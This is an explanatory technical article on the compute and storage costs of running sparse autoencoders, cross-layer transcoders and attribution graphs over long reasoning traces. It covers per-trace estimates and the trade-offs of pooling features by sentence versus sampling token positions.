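# The cost of applying sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs to long model outputs

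## What sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs compute

Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. A sparse dictionary takes the thousands of numbers that a language model holds at one point in a text and rewrites them as a few dozen active "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas. An attribution graph connects the features that are active on a text and shows which of them led the model to a particular piece of output. Researchers developed both tools on very short texts, but language models now write reasoning that runs to thousands of words. How much work it takes to apply the tools at that length depends heavily on what the analyst wants to know.

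### Inside a transformer

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It predicts the next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 predictions.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The residual stream is the running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information.

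Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between positions in the text through several heads working in parallel. At each position, every head gives a weight to each token so far and copies over a mixture of information in those proportions. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function through a large set of neurons, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

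Most neurons in a model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept across many of them. Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given text). From here on, "feature" means one such learned direction, which is usually inactive and often associated with a recognisable concept.

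### Three kinds of sparse dictionary

The simplest sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Let x be the activation vector at one token and one layer. The encoder computes a value for every feature:

a = σ(E x + b)

Each row of the matrix E is a direction, and multiplying it by x gives a score for how strongly x points that way. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero. A feature is active on a token if its value is above zero after this step. Two common versions of σ are JumpReLU, which keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and top-k, which keeps the k largest scores. With either version, whether a feature is active depends partly on the dictionary, so a concept can be weakly present in the model and still get a value of zero. The papers call the number of active features per token L0.

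The decoder rebuilds the vector from the active features:

x̂ = D a + c

Each column of D is the direction that one feature contributes, and c is a constant. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping few features active. The match is never perfect, and the error x − x̂ also matters in attribution graphs.

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model but not how the model computed it. A transcoder captures part of that computation by predicting an MLP block's output from its input, so its features stand in for the block's neurons. A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on CLTs.

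| Dictionary | Reads | Rebuilds | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | activations x at one place | the same x | a = σ(E x + b) | x̂ = D a + c |
| Per-layer transcoder | input x of one MLP block | output y of that block | a = σ(E x + b) | ŷ = D a + c |
| Cross-layer transcoder | residual stream x(m) at layer m | MLP outputs of layer m and all later layers | a(m) = JumpReLU(E(m) x(m)) | ŷ(m) = D(1→m) a(1) + … + D(m→m) a(m) |

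In the last row, the number in brackets is the layer, and D(1→m) is the matrix that carries features read at layer 1 to the output of layer m. For a model with 32 layers, per-layer transcoders need 32 decoder matrices and a CLT needs 528 (32 × 33 / 2).

The extra matrices in a CLT make explanations shorter. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. This is easier to read, but if the underlying model does build up its "Copenhagen" signal layer by layer, the CLT has replaced that process with a different one that gives the same result.

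When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer research model with their largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Barez and colleagues caution that the test used short sequences and that fidelity is lower on complex reasoning and arithmetic than on factual recall. Both limitations are directly relevant to long reasoning.

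### What an attribution graph contains

To build an attribution graph, the analyst runs the model on a text and rewrites the computation in terms of transcoder features. To make the rewritten version match the original exactly on that text, the analyst adds back whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct and holds the attention patterns and the model's internal rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The effect of one active feature on the score of a later one is then its activation multiplied by a fixed weight.

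The graph has four types of node:

- features, each at a particular token position, so that one feature active on 300 tokens gives 300 nodes;
- the embeddings of the tokens in the text;
- error nodes, which stand for the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct;
- output logits, the scores of the candidate next tokens.

An edge's weight is the source node's activation times the strength of its connection to the target node. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to that feature's score before its threshold. For example, a "say a capital city" feature with a score of 10 might receive 6 from a "capital" feature, 3 from a token embedding and 1 from an error node (invented numbers). Error nodes have no labels or incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there.

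An attribution graph explains one output token, the target token. The method starts from that token's logit and works backwards through everything that fed into it, using one backward pass through the model per node explored. All the earlier text counts as input, including text the model wrote. When Anthropic (2025) released open tools for the method that May, it said the graphs partially reveal the steps a model took to decide on a particular output. Barez and colleagues make the same point about most current methods for tracing computations inside models, and say that behaviour unfolding over many generated tokens remains hard to summarise. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses the term differently, for a graph of how the prompt and earlier generated tokens influence each new token.

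Raw graphs are too big to read, and Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the target token. Their default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. The analyst then merges nodes that play the same role into supernodes. For example, three features that responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts could be merged because only the word's first letter mattered for that prompt.

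Because attribution graphs hold attention fixed, they show what information moved from one position to another but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features at option B but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Written reasoning often refers back to its own earlier lines, so this gap probably matters more in a long output than in a one-line prompt.

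An attribution graph describes a rewritten version of the model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### How short the original prompts were

The worked examples in *Circuit Tracing* are very short. In one, the model receives "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features that promote the word's first letter, then features that promote "DAG" as a whole. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts through the attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

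Another prompt is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of sports in general. The other starts from Michael Jordan's name and raises the logit of "basketball" while lowering that of "football".

The shortest prompt is "calc: 36+59=", run on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features track the rough size of the sum and others track its last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. They warn against reading too much into this, because suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

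Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a wider set of behaviours in the same model. Their introductory example is a nine-word prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows "Texas" as an intermediate step before the model outputs "Austin". Even with prompts this short, they estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of those they tried.

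Replications by other groups kept to the same scale. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode describe graphs for a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" and for an English sentence about a war that began in 1711. They also stress that a graph records one run. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

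Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for lay readers, says that the prompts in these studies have "tens of words", while the thinking of modern models has "thousands of words". It says that handling the longer text will require improving both the method and how people interpret its results.

### A 10,000-token trace and three questions to ask of it

Every calculation below uses the same example trace, meaning the full text a model generates for one task, including its written reasoning. The trace has 10,000 tokens in about 400 sentences, an average of 25 tokens each. The model has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 attention heads per layer, the same dimensions as Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionary has 131,072 features at each layer, 32 times the width of the model. At each layer, 64 features are active per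 token, which is within the range of 32 to 150 that Barez and colleagues give as common for top-k dictionaries. The hardware is a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, doing 5e14 (500 trillion) operations a second. Ameisen and colleagues imply this rate when they equate 3.8e20 operations of CLT training with roughly 210 H100 hours.

Multiplying these constants gives 2,048 active features per token across the 32 layers and about 20.5 million over the whole trace. A ten-token prompt run through the same dictionary gives about 20,000. Some published counts are per layer and others cover the whole model, so they can't be compared directly. The largest CLTs in *Circuit Tracing* averaged 88 active features per token across all layers for the 18-layer model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 64 used here is smaller than either figure, but it is a per-layer count, so the total per token is many times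 larger.

What the analyst should do with 20.5 million active features depends on the question. Some analysts are searching: does a particular feature appear in this trace, and where? A safety team might look for the "harmful request" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Search needs only the encoder, with no decoder and no graph. It also tolerates vagueness about location, because knowing that a feature fired somewhere in sentence 212 is enough to go and read sentence 212. The analyst can therefore use pooling, which replaces a feature's values over several tokens by one number, such as the maximum or the mean. Skipping tokens is far riskier. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model writes a rhyming couplet, they found features for the planned rhyme "rabbit" that were active only on the line break before the second line. An analyst who sampled every tenth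 token would probably have missed them. (For a concept known in advance, Barez and colleagues consider a supervised method such as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, the more direct instrument.)

Comparison measures how two sets of traces differ, such as those that reached a right answer and those that reached a wrong one. The result is a difference in feature frequencies over many traces, so missing a feature occasionally does little harm and sampling positions is reasonable. However, a shortcut can bias the result if it affects the two sets unequally. For example, if the traces with wrong answers tend to be longer, almost any feature will have a higher maximum activation in them because it has more tokens on which to fire.

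An attribution graph is the tool for explaining why the model wrote a particular token or took a particular step. The graph can be pruned, since most nodes contribute little to any one target. But early parts of the text can't be discarded in advance, because the cause may lie anywhere before the target. The plan for "rabbit", for example, appeared a whole line before the word. A reasoning step usually takes up a sentence or more, around 25 tokens in this trace, while a graph has one target token, so the analyst must first choose a token to represent the step.

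## Running a dictionary over the whole output and storing the result

Search, comparison and explanation all begin with finding the active features at every token. For the example trace, this takes about a second of GPU time and produces a file of about 123 MB, so the length of the output is not much of a problem at this stage. Training a dictionary takes far more compute, and most analysts will use an already released one. Released dictionaries were mostly trained on pretraining text, and it is uncertain how well they describe token 9,000 of a reasoning trace. All figures below for the example trace are calculated from the constants given earlier, not measured.

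### Replaying and encoding the trace

The model wrote the trace one token at a time, but the analyst can replay the finished text in a single forward pass. Attention in these models draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activations at token 5,000 don't depend on anything after it. The replay therefore reproduces what the model computed while writing, apart from small rounding differences. The analyst should save the token IDs as well as the text, because tokenizing the text again can give a slightly different sequence. The replay also has to include the prompt and any formatting markers.

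The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model over the saved tokens and collect the vectors that the dictionary reads at each layer.
2. Run each vector through that layer's encoder.
3. Write down the index and value of every non-zero feature, discard the rest, and move on to the next layer.

Processing one layer at a time limits memory use. At 16 bits per number, the scores for one layer over the whole trace take 2.6 GB, and the scores for all 32 layers would take 84 GB.

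One layer's encoder has 131,072 × 4,096 weights, or about 537 million. Each weight requires a multiplication and an addition, so encoding takes about 1.1 billion operations per token per layer, or 34 billion over 32 layers. Counted the same way, the model's own pass takes about 16 billion operations per token, so encoding takes about twice as much computation as running the model. Over 10,000 tokens, encoding takes 0.7 seconds on the H100 and the model's pass takes 0.3. This leaves out comparing pairs of tokens in attention, which grows with the length of the text but adds only about 5% to the total at 10,000 tokens.

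The rule that decides which features count as active affects how much of this work the analyst can skip. With JumpReLU, an analyst looking for one known feature needs only that feature's row of the encoder and its threshold, which takes about 8,000 operations per token. With top-k, the analyst has to score every feature in the layer to learn whether that feature is active.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rules on CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model about the same size as the one in the example. The paper's own rule picks the 360 highest-scoring features per token across all 36 layers together. An analyst using it can't finalize the features for any layer until the last layer is done, but can handle this by keeping the 360 best candidates from each layer and merging them at the end.

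Zhuo and colleagues also tested BatchTopK, which picks the highest scores across a whole batch of training tokens. An analyst with one trace has no such batch, so the method substitutes a fixed threshold per feature, which the developers estimate after training. With these thresholds, the average number of active features fell from 360 to 289, and the share of variance unexplained (the squared reconstruction error divided by the spread of the activations around their mean) rose from 27.0% to 29.0%. The researchers attribute this to thresholds that are too high, especially for rare features. This is a problem for search, where the feature of interest is often rare.

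### When the decoder is needed

At 16 bits per number, the encoders take 34 GB and the decoders another 34 GB, about 69 GB in total. The model needs 16 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so it can hold the model and the encoders but not the decoders as well. The analyst needs the decoders only to measure the reconstruction error or build a graph.

Encoding with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes as much compute as encoding with a set of per-layer transcoders, but the CLT's 528 decoder matrices take up 567 GB. Multiplying by all of these matrices in full would take about 570 billion operations per token, or 11 seconds for the trace.

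Almost all of that work multiplies zeros. With 64 active features out of 131,072, a decoder that looks up only the active columns does about 2,000 times fewer operations. The actual speedup is much smaller, because a GPU fetches scattered columns far less efficiently than it multiplies large blocks. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training and using CLTs, reports timings of both approaches on a model of width 2,048. For dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the model, the sparse method was faster only below about 20, 50 and 100 active features respectively. The example dictionary is 32 times as wide as its model and has 64 active features, so sparse decoding should still be faster.

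### What to keep on disk

The analyst can keep the trace in several forms, and they differ in size by a factor of about two million.

| What is kept | One trace | 100,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Text, or the token numbers | 40 KB | 4 GB |
| Non-zero features (4-byte index, 2-byte value) | 123 MB | 12 TB |
| Raw activations, one vector per layer at 16 bits | 2.6 GB | 262 TB |
| All feature values, zeros included | 84 GB | 8,400 TB |

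Storing only the non-zero features is sensible for most purposes and takes about a twentieth of the space of the raw activations. Packing each feature into a 17-bit index, which is enough for 131,072 features, and an 8-bit value reduces the trace to 64 MB. Summarising features by sentence would save much more space but lose their exact positions.

Disk space grows in proportion to the number of active features. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs at several sizes and found that doubling the number of active features lowered the unexplained variance by about 9%, which would reduce 27% to roughly 25%. In the example, this would double the file from 123 MB to 246 MB. Doubling the number of features in the dictionary lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. This adds one bit to each index, so the file hardly grows, but the encoding work doubles.

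A file sorted by token suits an analyst who reads traces one at a time, but someone searching for one feature in 100,000 traces would have to scan all 12 TB. If the file is sorted by feature instead, they only have to read the entries for that feature, which take up about 3 MB on average.

The sparse file leaves out whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The error vectors would take as much space to store as the raw activations. An analyst who needs the errors, for example to build an attribution graph, is usually better off running the model again.

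### Storing or recomputing

Since the whole computation takes about a second per trace, the analyst could keep only the text and encode it again for each new question. Re-encoding 100,000 traces takes about 28 H100-hours. For a question about one feature halfway up the model, the analyst can stop the model at layer 16 and encode only that layer, which takes about 5 hours. Reading the stored features takes about 3.5 hours at 1 GB a second and needs no GPU. Considering only time, storing the features is worthwhile if someone needs all of them a second time.

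Changing the dictionary makes the stored features useless, but new ones can be recomputed from the text with any dictionary. A project that is still choosing between dictionaries should probably store only the text, and one that has settled on a dictionary and expects many queries should store the features.

Storing raw activations is harder to justify for analysis. The model recomputes them in about 0.3 seconds, so a disk would have to deliver more than 8 GB a second to keep up. Storing them can make more sense for training dictionaries, which may use the same activations many times. Draye and colleagues found that, on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, reading activations from a cache was faster than computing them during training. Writing the cache takes time, so caching saves time overall only if each activation is reused enough times. Splitting the writing among more workers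 shortens that step.

They shrank the cache for their 300-million-token run from about 20 TB to about 4 TB by storing each value in 8 bits with one scale factor per layer and then applying a standard compression program. They report compression of up to 3.6 times, but that would leave 5.6 TB, and reaching 4 TB would take a factor of 5. The starting figure is also lower than expected. Storing one 16-bit vector per layer takes about 20 TB for this model and run, but training a transcoder needs both the input and the output of each MLP block, which would take 39 TB. The model's dimensions are therefore a better basis for estimating disk space than the reported figures.

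Draye and colleagues also report a 12.5% reconstruction error from the 8-bit step but don't define the measure. If 12.5% is the length of the error relative to the length of the vector, the loss is small, at under 2% of the squared length. If it is a share of variance, it is half the 25% that their trained dictionary leaves unexplained. Rounding stored feature values should do less harm, because the index that identifies each feature stays exact.

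### What the dictionary itself costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens takes 210 H100-hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2. The example GPU's speed was calculated from this estimate. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 H100-hours.

Counting six operations per dictionary weight per token (two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass) reproduces both estimates to within about 5%. The example dictionary has 4.2 million features in total. By the same rule, training it on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,000 H100-hours as a CLT and about 340 as a set of SAEs or per-layer transcoders. Encoding 100,000 traces takes 28 H100-hours, so even in a large study, running a CLT takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to train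 one.

Actual runs take longer than the six-operation rule implies. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17.6 hours on eight H100s, or about 141 H100-hours. The rule gives 21 H100-hours for that run, so it was nearly seven times slower than the ideal rate. Some of the gap comes from traffic between GPUs, which a single-GPU replay avoids, but a prudent estimate for encoding is still several seconds per trace instead of one.

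Several methods make training more efficient. Zhuo and colleagues used sparse decoding and divided the weights differently among 128 GPUs, which reduced a training step from 1.03 seconds to 0.36. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's technical paper on its dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, also describes using sparse decoding, and starting each multi-layer dictionary from trained single-layer ones. Even so, the team trained CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

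Training an SAE on averaged activations takes much less compute than training it on individual tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes an SAE trained on the mean activation over a whole span of text. Averaging reduced 266 million tokens to 1.58 million samples, so training took about 1.5 hours on four H100s. The resulting dictionary describes spans, so it can't supply the token-level features that attribution graphs need.

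### Whether a released dictionary fits a long reasoning trace

The usual tests of dictionaries use much shorter texts than the example trace. McDougall and colleagues measured reconstruction on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, each about a tenth of the trace's length. Research on written reasoning uses sequences of similar or shorter length. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trained an SAE on reasoning traces in sequences of 1,024 tokens. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) capped inputs at 256 tokens and used activations only from the last token. Zhuo and colleagues drew up to 512 random positions from each training sequence, so their CLT does learn from late positions when the source text is long. But they report error averaged over positions, which could hide a rise towards the end.

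Representations at late positions may differ from those at early ones. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* argues that much of a token's representation encodes where the token is in the context and what comes next. A dictionary trained only on the first 1,000 positions would then have to describe position 9,000 with features learned from earlier ones. This may matter little for a feature such as "capital city", which should look much the same anywhere in a text, but it could matter more for whatever the model uses to keep track of a long argument.

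The kind of text may matter as much as its length. Large SAE releases rely heavily on pretraining text. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven models, only one of them instruction-tuned. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, but its SAEs were trained on educational web pages. The only set its comparison of open dictionaries lists for Llama 3.1 8B itself, Llama Scope, was also trained on a general text corpus. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained its SAEs on fixed-length chunks of pretraining text and used them to study reasoning.

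Gemma Scope 2 comes closer to real use because, for the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues continued training the base models' dictionaries on replies that the chat models had written. They cite earlier work in which dictionaries carried over from base to chat models without replacing many features. Google DeepMind (2025) suggests using the release to study discrepancies between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. The evidence on transfer is encouraging for chat, but chat replies are usually much shorter than reasoning traces, so it doesn't settle whether the dictionaries transfer to long reasoning.

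A few groups have trained dictionaries directly on reasoning traces. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) used all of OpenThoughts-114K, a collection of mathematics, science and code traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) trained a crosscoder, a dictionary shared between two models, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. The distilled model has the same shape as the one in the example, but the crosscoder covers only layer 15. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained SAEs at six layers on activations averaged over each sentence. It used 430,122 sentences from 12,102 prompts, or about 36 per prompt, while the example trace has 400 sentences.

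| Source | Model | Dictionary | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | SAEs and transcoders at every layer | pretraining text, then the chat models' own replies |
| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | SAEs at every layer, 50 or 100 active features | in-house pretraining text |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | instruction-tuned Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs | educational web pages |
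| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT over all 36 layers, 360 active features per token | pretraining text, written reasoning and instructions, 5:2:1 |
| *Thinking vs. NoThinking* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAE at layer 13, 65,536 features | reasoning on mathematics problems |

No dictionary in the table both covers every layer of a reasoning-trained model and was trained on that model's long traces. The CLT from Zhuo and colleagues is probably the closest for attribution graphs, since a quarter of its training mix was written reasoning, but it was built for a base model.

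Even a dictionary trained on reasoning traces may fail to capture the reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the activations in a reasoning trace combine a stable cue, such as the recurring word "wait", with the reasoning itself, which varies in many directions at once. A sparse dictionary has to describe each token with few features. This favours the cue, which needs only a few, over the reasoning, which needs many, even when the dictionary contains every direction needed to describe the reasoning exactly. The analysis idealises training, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does. An analyst who finds a feature that is common in reasoning traces and rare elsewhere should check whether it only follows particular words.

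The share of total variance an SAE explains is a poor guide to its fit because a few huge activation values can dominate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction almost perfectly and still do badly on everything else. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the huge values sit mainly at the first token, and leaving it out cut the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. For the example model, the analyst should therefore drop the first token before computing any score. This doesn't solve the problem in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the direction's share stayed at 99.7%.

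Averages over layers also hide large differences between them. When Zhuo and colleagues gave each layer ten active features, their dictionary left 27.6% of the variance unexplained overall, but over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer.

An analyst can measure the dictionary's fit on the trace itself with little extra compute. The replay already produces the activations and active features, and decoding those features with an SAE or per-layer transcoder takes about 17 million operations per token. The analyst computes the share of variance unexplained for each layer and each block of 1,000 tokens, leaving out the first token, and compares the last block with the first. The same calculation on ordinary web text gives a baseline.

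For a JumpReLU dictionary, the number of active features per token is also worth plotting, because a steady drift along the trace suggests that the thresholds no longer suit the activations. A top-k dictionary uses the same number of features on every token, so a misfit will show only in the reconstruction error. If that error rises towards the end of the trace, more of the influence in attribution graphs for late tokens will probably pass through error nodes.

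## Summarising features by sentence or sampling positions

The 123 MB file of active features is too long to read. An analyst can reduce it to roughly 5 MB by pooling each feature's values over each sentence, or by sampling a small share of the tokens and keeping every feature active there. Pooling loses the exact positions of activations, while sampling misses any activations at the skipped tokens. The sizes and probabilities are again calculated rather than measured, and the probabilities assume that a feature's activations on different tokens are independent.

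### Pooling the tokens of a sentence

The simplest pooling rules take a feature's maximum, mean or sum over the sentence, the number of tokens on which it is active, or its value on the last token. The table applies them to two invented features in a 25-token sentence.

| Rule | Feature with value 12 on one token, 0 elsewhere | Feature with value 1 on all 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 12 | 1 |
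| Mean | 0.48 | 1 |
| Sum | 12 | 25 |
| Count | 1 | 25 |
| Last token | 0, unless the spike falls there | 1 |

Ranking features by their maximum activation puts a spike above a steady feature, while ranking by mean or sum does the reverse. A spike might be the planned rhyme "rabbit" on a line break, and a steady feature might mark the topic or tone of a passage. The mean and the sum give the same order within a sentence, but the order can differ between sentences, because doubling a sentence's length doubles a steady feature's sum and halves a single spike's mean.

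Taking a feature's maximum activation over a sentence can produce false alarms. A feature that fires by chance on 1% of tokens appears in 22% of 25-token sentences (1 − 0.99^25) and 39% of 50-token ones. This mostly affects common features. With 64 of 131,072 features active per token, the average feature is active on 0.05% of tokens and would appear by chance in about 1.2% of 25-token sentences. Requiring a feature to be active on at least two tokens cuts the 22% for 25-token sentences to 2.6%, but it also removes every one-token spike. Raising the minimum activation loses fewer real spikes if the chance firings are weak, which the analyst can check by reading a few of them.

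Taking the last token relies on the model having gathered the sentence's content there. As some support for this, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* cites earlier work which found that the activation at a full stop carries summary information about the preceding sentence. But a feature active on one random token in a 25-token sentence has only a 4% chance of being active on the last one.

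### Keeping only the strongest features

Pooling alone may not shrink the file much. Each sentence has 1,600 active entries per layer (25 tokens × 64), and pooling merges only those that belong to the same feature. If each feature is active on four of the 25 tokens, 400 features per layer remain and the file is still 31 MB. Keeping only the top 64 per layer reduces each sentence to 2,048 entries and the file to 4.9 MB.

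This cut needs a ranking, and the ranking has the same bias as the pooling rule. Ranking by the maximum fills the list with features that spike, while ranking by the mean fills it with features that are active throughout. A feature that is active almost everywhere, perhaps because it marks the general format of a reasoning trace, would take one of the 64 places in each of the 400 sentences without helping to distinguish them. Dividing each value by the feature's average on ordinary reasoning text moves such features down the list.

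Discarding weaker features can also lose information that is only visible when many features are taken together. Chen and colleagues took feature values from a run of Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on a prompt with worked solutions and transplanted them into a run without those solutions. They ranked features by how much their values differed between the two runs, then compared transplanting the top-ranked features with transplanting a random set. The useful information was spread widely across features, not confined to the top-ranked ones. Their ranking isn't the same as ranking by activation, but the result suggests that a short list of features may miss some of a sentence's content.

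The position of the maximum within the sentence and the number of tokens on which the feature was active are also worth recording. At one byte each, they increase the file from 4.9 MB to 6.6 MB. The count distinguishes a feature that spikes briefly from one that stays active, and the position lets the analyst find the token where the maximum occurred.

### Where a sentence ends

All of this assumes that the trace divides into sentences of about 25 tokens. Prose mostly does, but reasoning traces also contain code, equations and lists. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, split two mathematics datasets and one code dataset into steps at punctuation or line breaks. The rule is sensible, but they did not compare it with any other.

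Splitting at every full stop breaks up "3.14" and "np.mean(x)", and turns the "1." at the start of a list item into a separate sentence. Splitting only at a full stop followed by a space avoids the first two errors, but a 600-token function may contain none, so the whole function becomes one sentence. Splitting at line breaks handles code better, but divides a derivation into lines that don't make sense alone.

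These errors distort the summary because each unit gets the same 64 places per layer whatever its length. The two-token fragment "1." has at most 128 active entries per layer, so the summary keeps at least half of them, but the 600-token function has 38,400. There, a one-token spike of 12 has a mean of 0.02, and a feature that fires by chance on 1% of tokens is 99.8% likely to have a nonzero maximum. A comparison of two sets of traces could then show a difference that exists only because one set contains more code.

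It is more reliable to find the code blocks, displayed equations and lists first, then split code by statement and lists by item, and keep each equation whole. The analyst then merges units shorter than about eight tokens with a neighbour and splits those longer than about 60. The exact limits matter less than using the same ones for every trace. Fixed windows of 25 tokens are cruder but make values comparable across the whole trace. If each window overlaps the next by half, a short event near the boundary of one window falls well inside another. With either method, the analyst should save the positions of each unit's first and last tokens, since some tokenizers store a full stop and the line break after it as one token.

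### Sampling positions

A random 5% sample of the trace has about 500 tokens, and storing all 64 features per layer for each token takes 6.1 MB. The chance that the sample includes at least one token where a given feature is active is 23% (1 − 0.95^5) if the feature is active on 5 tokens and 99% if it is active on 100. For a one-token event such as the planned rhyme, the chance is 5%.

Evenly spaced samples are better than random ones at catching features that stay active over many adjacent tokens. Taking every twentieth token always hits a run of 20 adjacent tokens, while a random sample of the same size misses it 36% of the time. Even spacing can mislead when the text repeats at a regular interval. If the rows of a table are 20 tokens long, every sample lands in the same column. Picking one random token from each block of 20 avoids this and keeps most of the advantage.

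An event-triggered sample takes specific kinds of token, such as line breaks, sentence ends or words like "wait". Keeping the last token of all 400 sentences takes 4.9 MB, the same as the top 64 pooled features. A sample of line breaks would have included the rhyme plan. But the analyst has to know in advance which tokens matter, and features at chosen tokens are a poor guide to how common anything is in the rest of the trace. One option is to keep both random and event-triggered samples and label them, so that the analyst can estimate frequencies from the random tokens and inspect the chosen ones.

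Sampling also saves GPU time, unlike pooling, which needs the features of every token first. The model still takes about 0.3 seconds to process the whole trace, but encoding time falls from 0.7 seconds to 0.04, so an analyst could sample about three traces in the time it takes to process and encode one fully. Sampling is usually the better choice for comparing sets of traces. With 1,000 traces in each set, a 5% sample covers 500,000 tokens per set, and the sampling error in the measured frequency of a feature active on 1% of tokens is about 0.014 percentage points. The actual error is larger because activations come in clusters, but variation between traces will probably matter more than the tokens the sample missed.

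### Averaging before the dictionary

The analyst can also average the raw activations over a sentence and run the dictionary once on the result. For a 25-token sentence, this takes 25 times less encoding work, but it gives a different result from averaging the features. Before the threshold, the encoder only multiplies and adds, so a feature's score on the averaged activation equals the average of its scores on the tokens. If a feature scores 12 on one token and −1 on the other 24, averaging after the threshold gives 0.48, but averaging before it gives −0.48, which the threshold then sets to zero.

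With a JumpReLU dictionary, averaging a sentence's activations before encoding them can lose features but not add any, because a feature below its threshold on every token is also below it on the average. With a top-k dictionary, averaging first can also add features. If k is 64, a feature that ranks 70th on every token is never selected, but it may rank near the top on the average if different features outrank it on each token. Averaging first can therefore reveal something the model represents weakly throughout a sentence.

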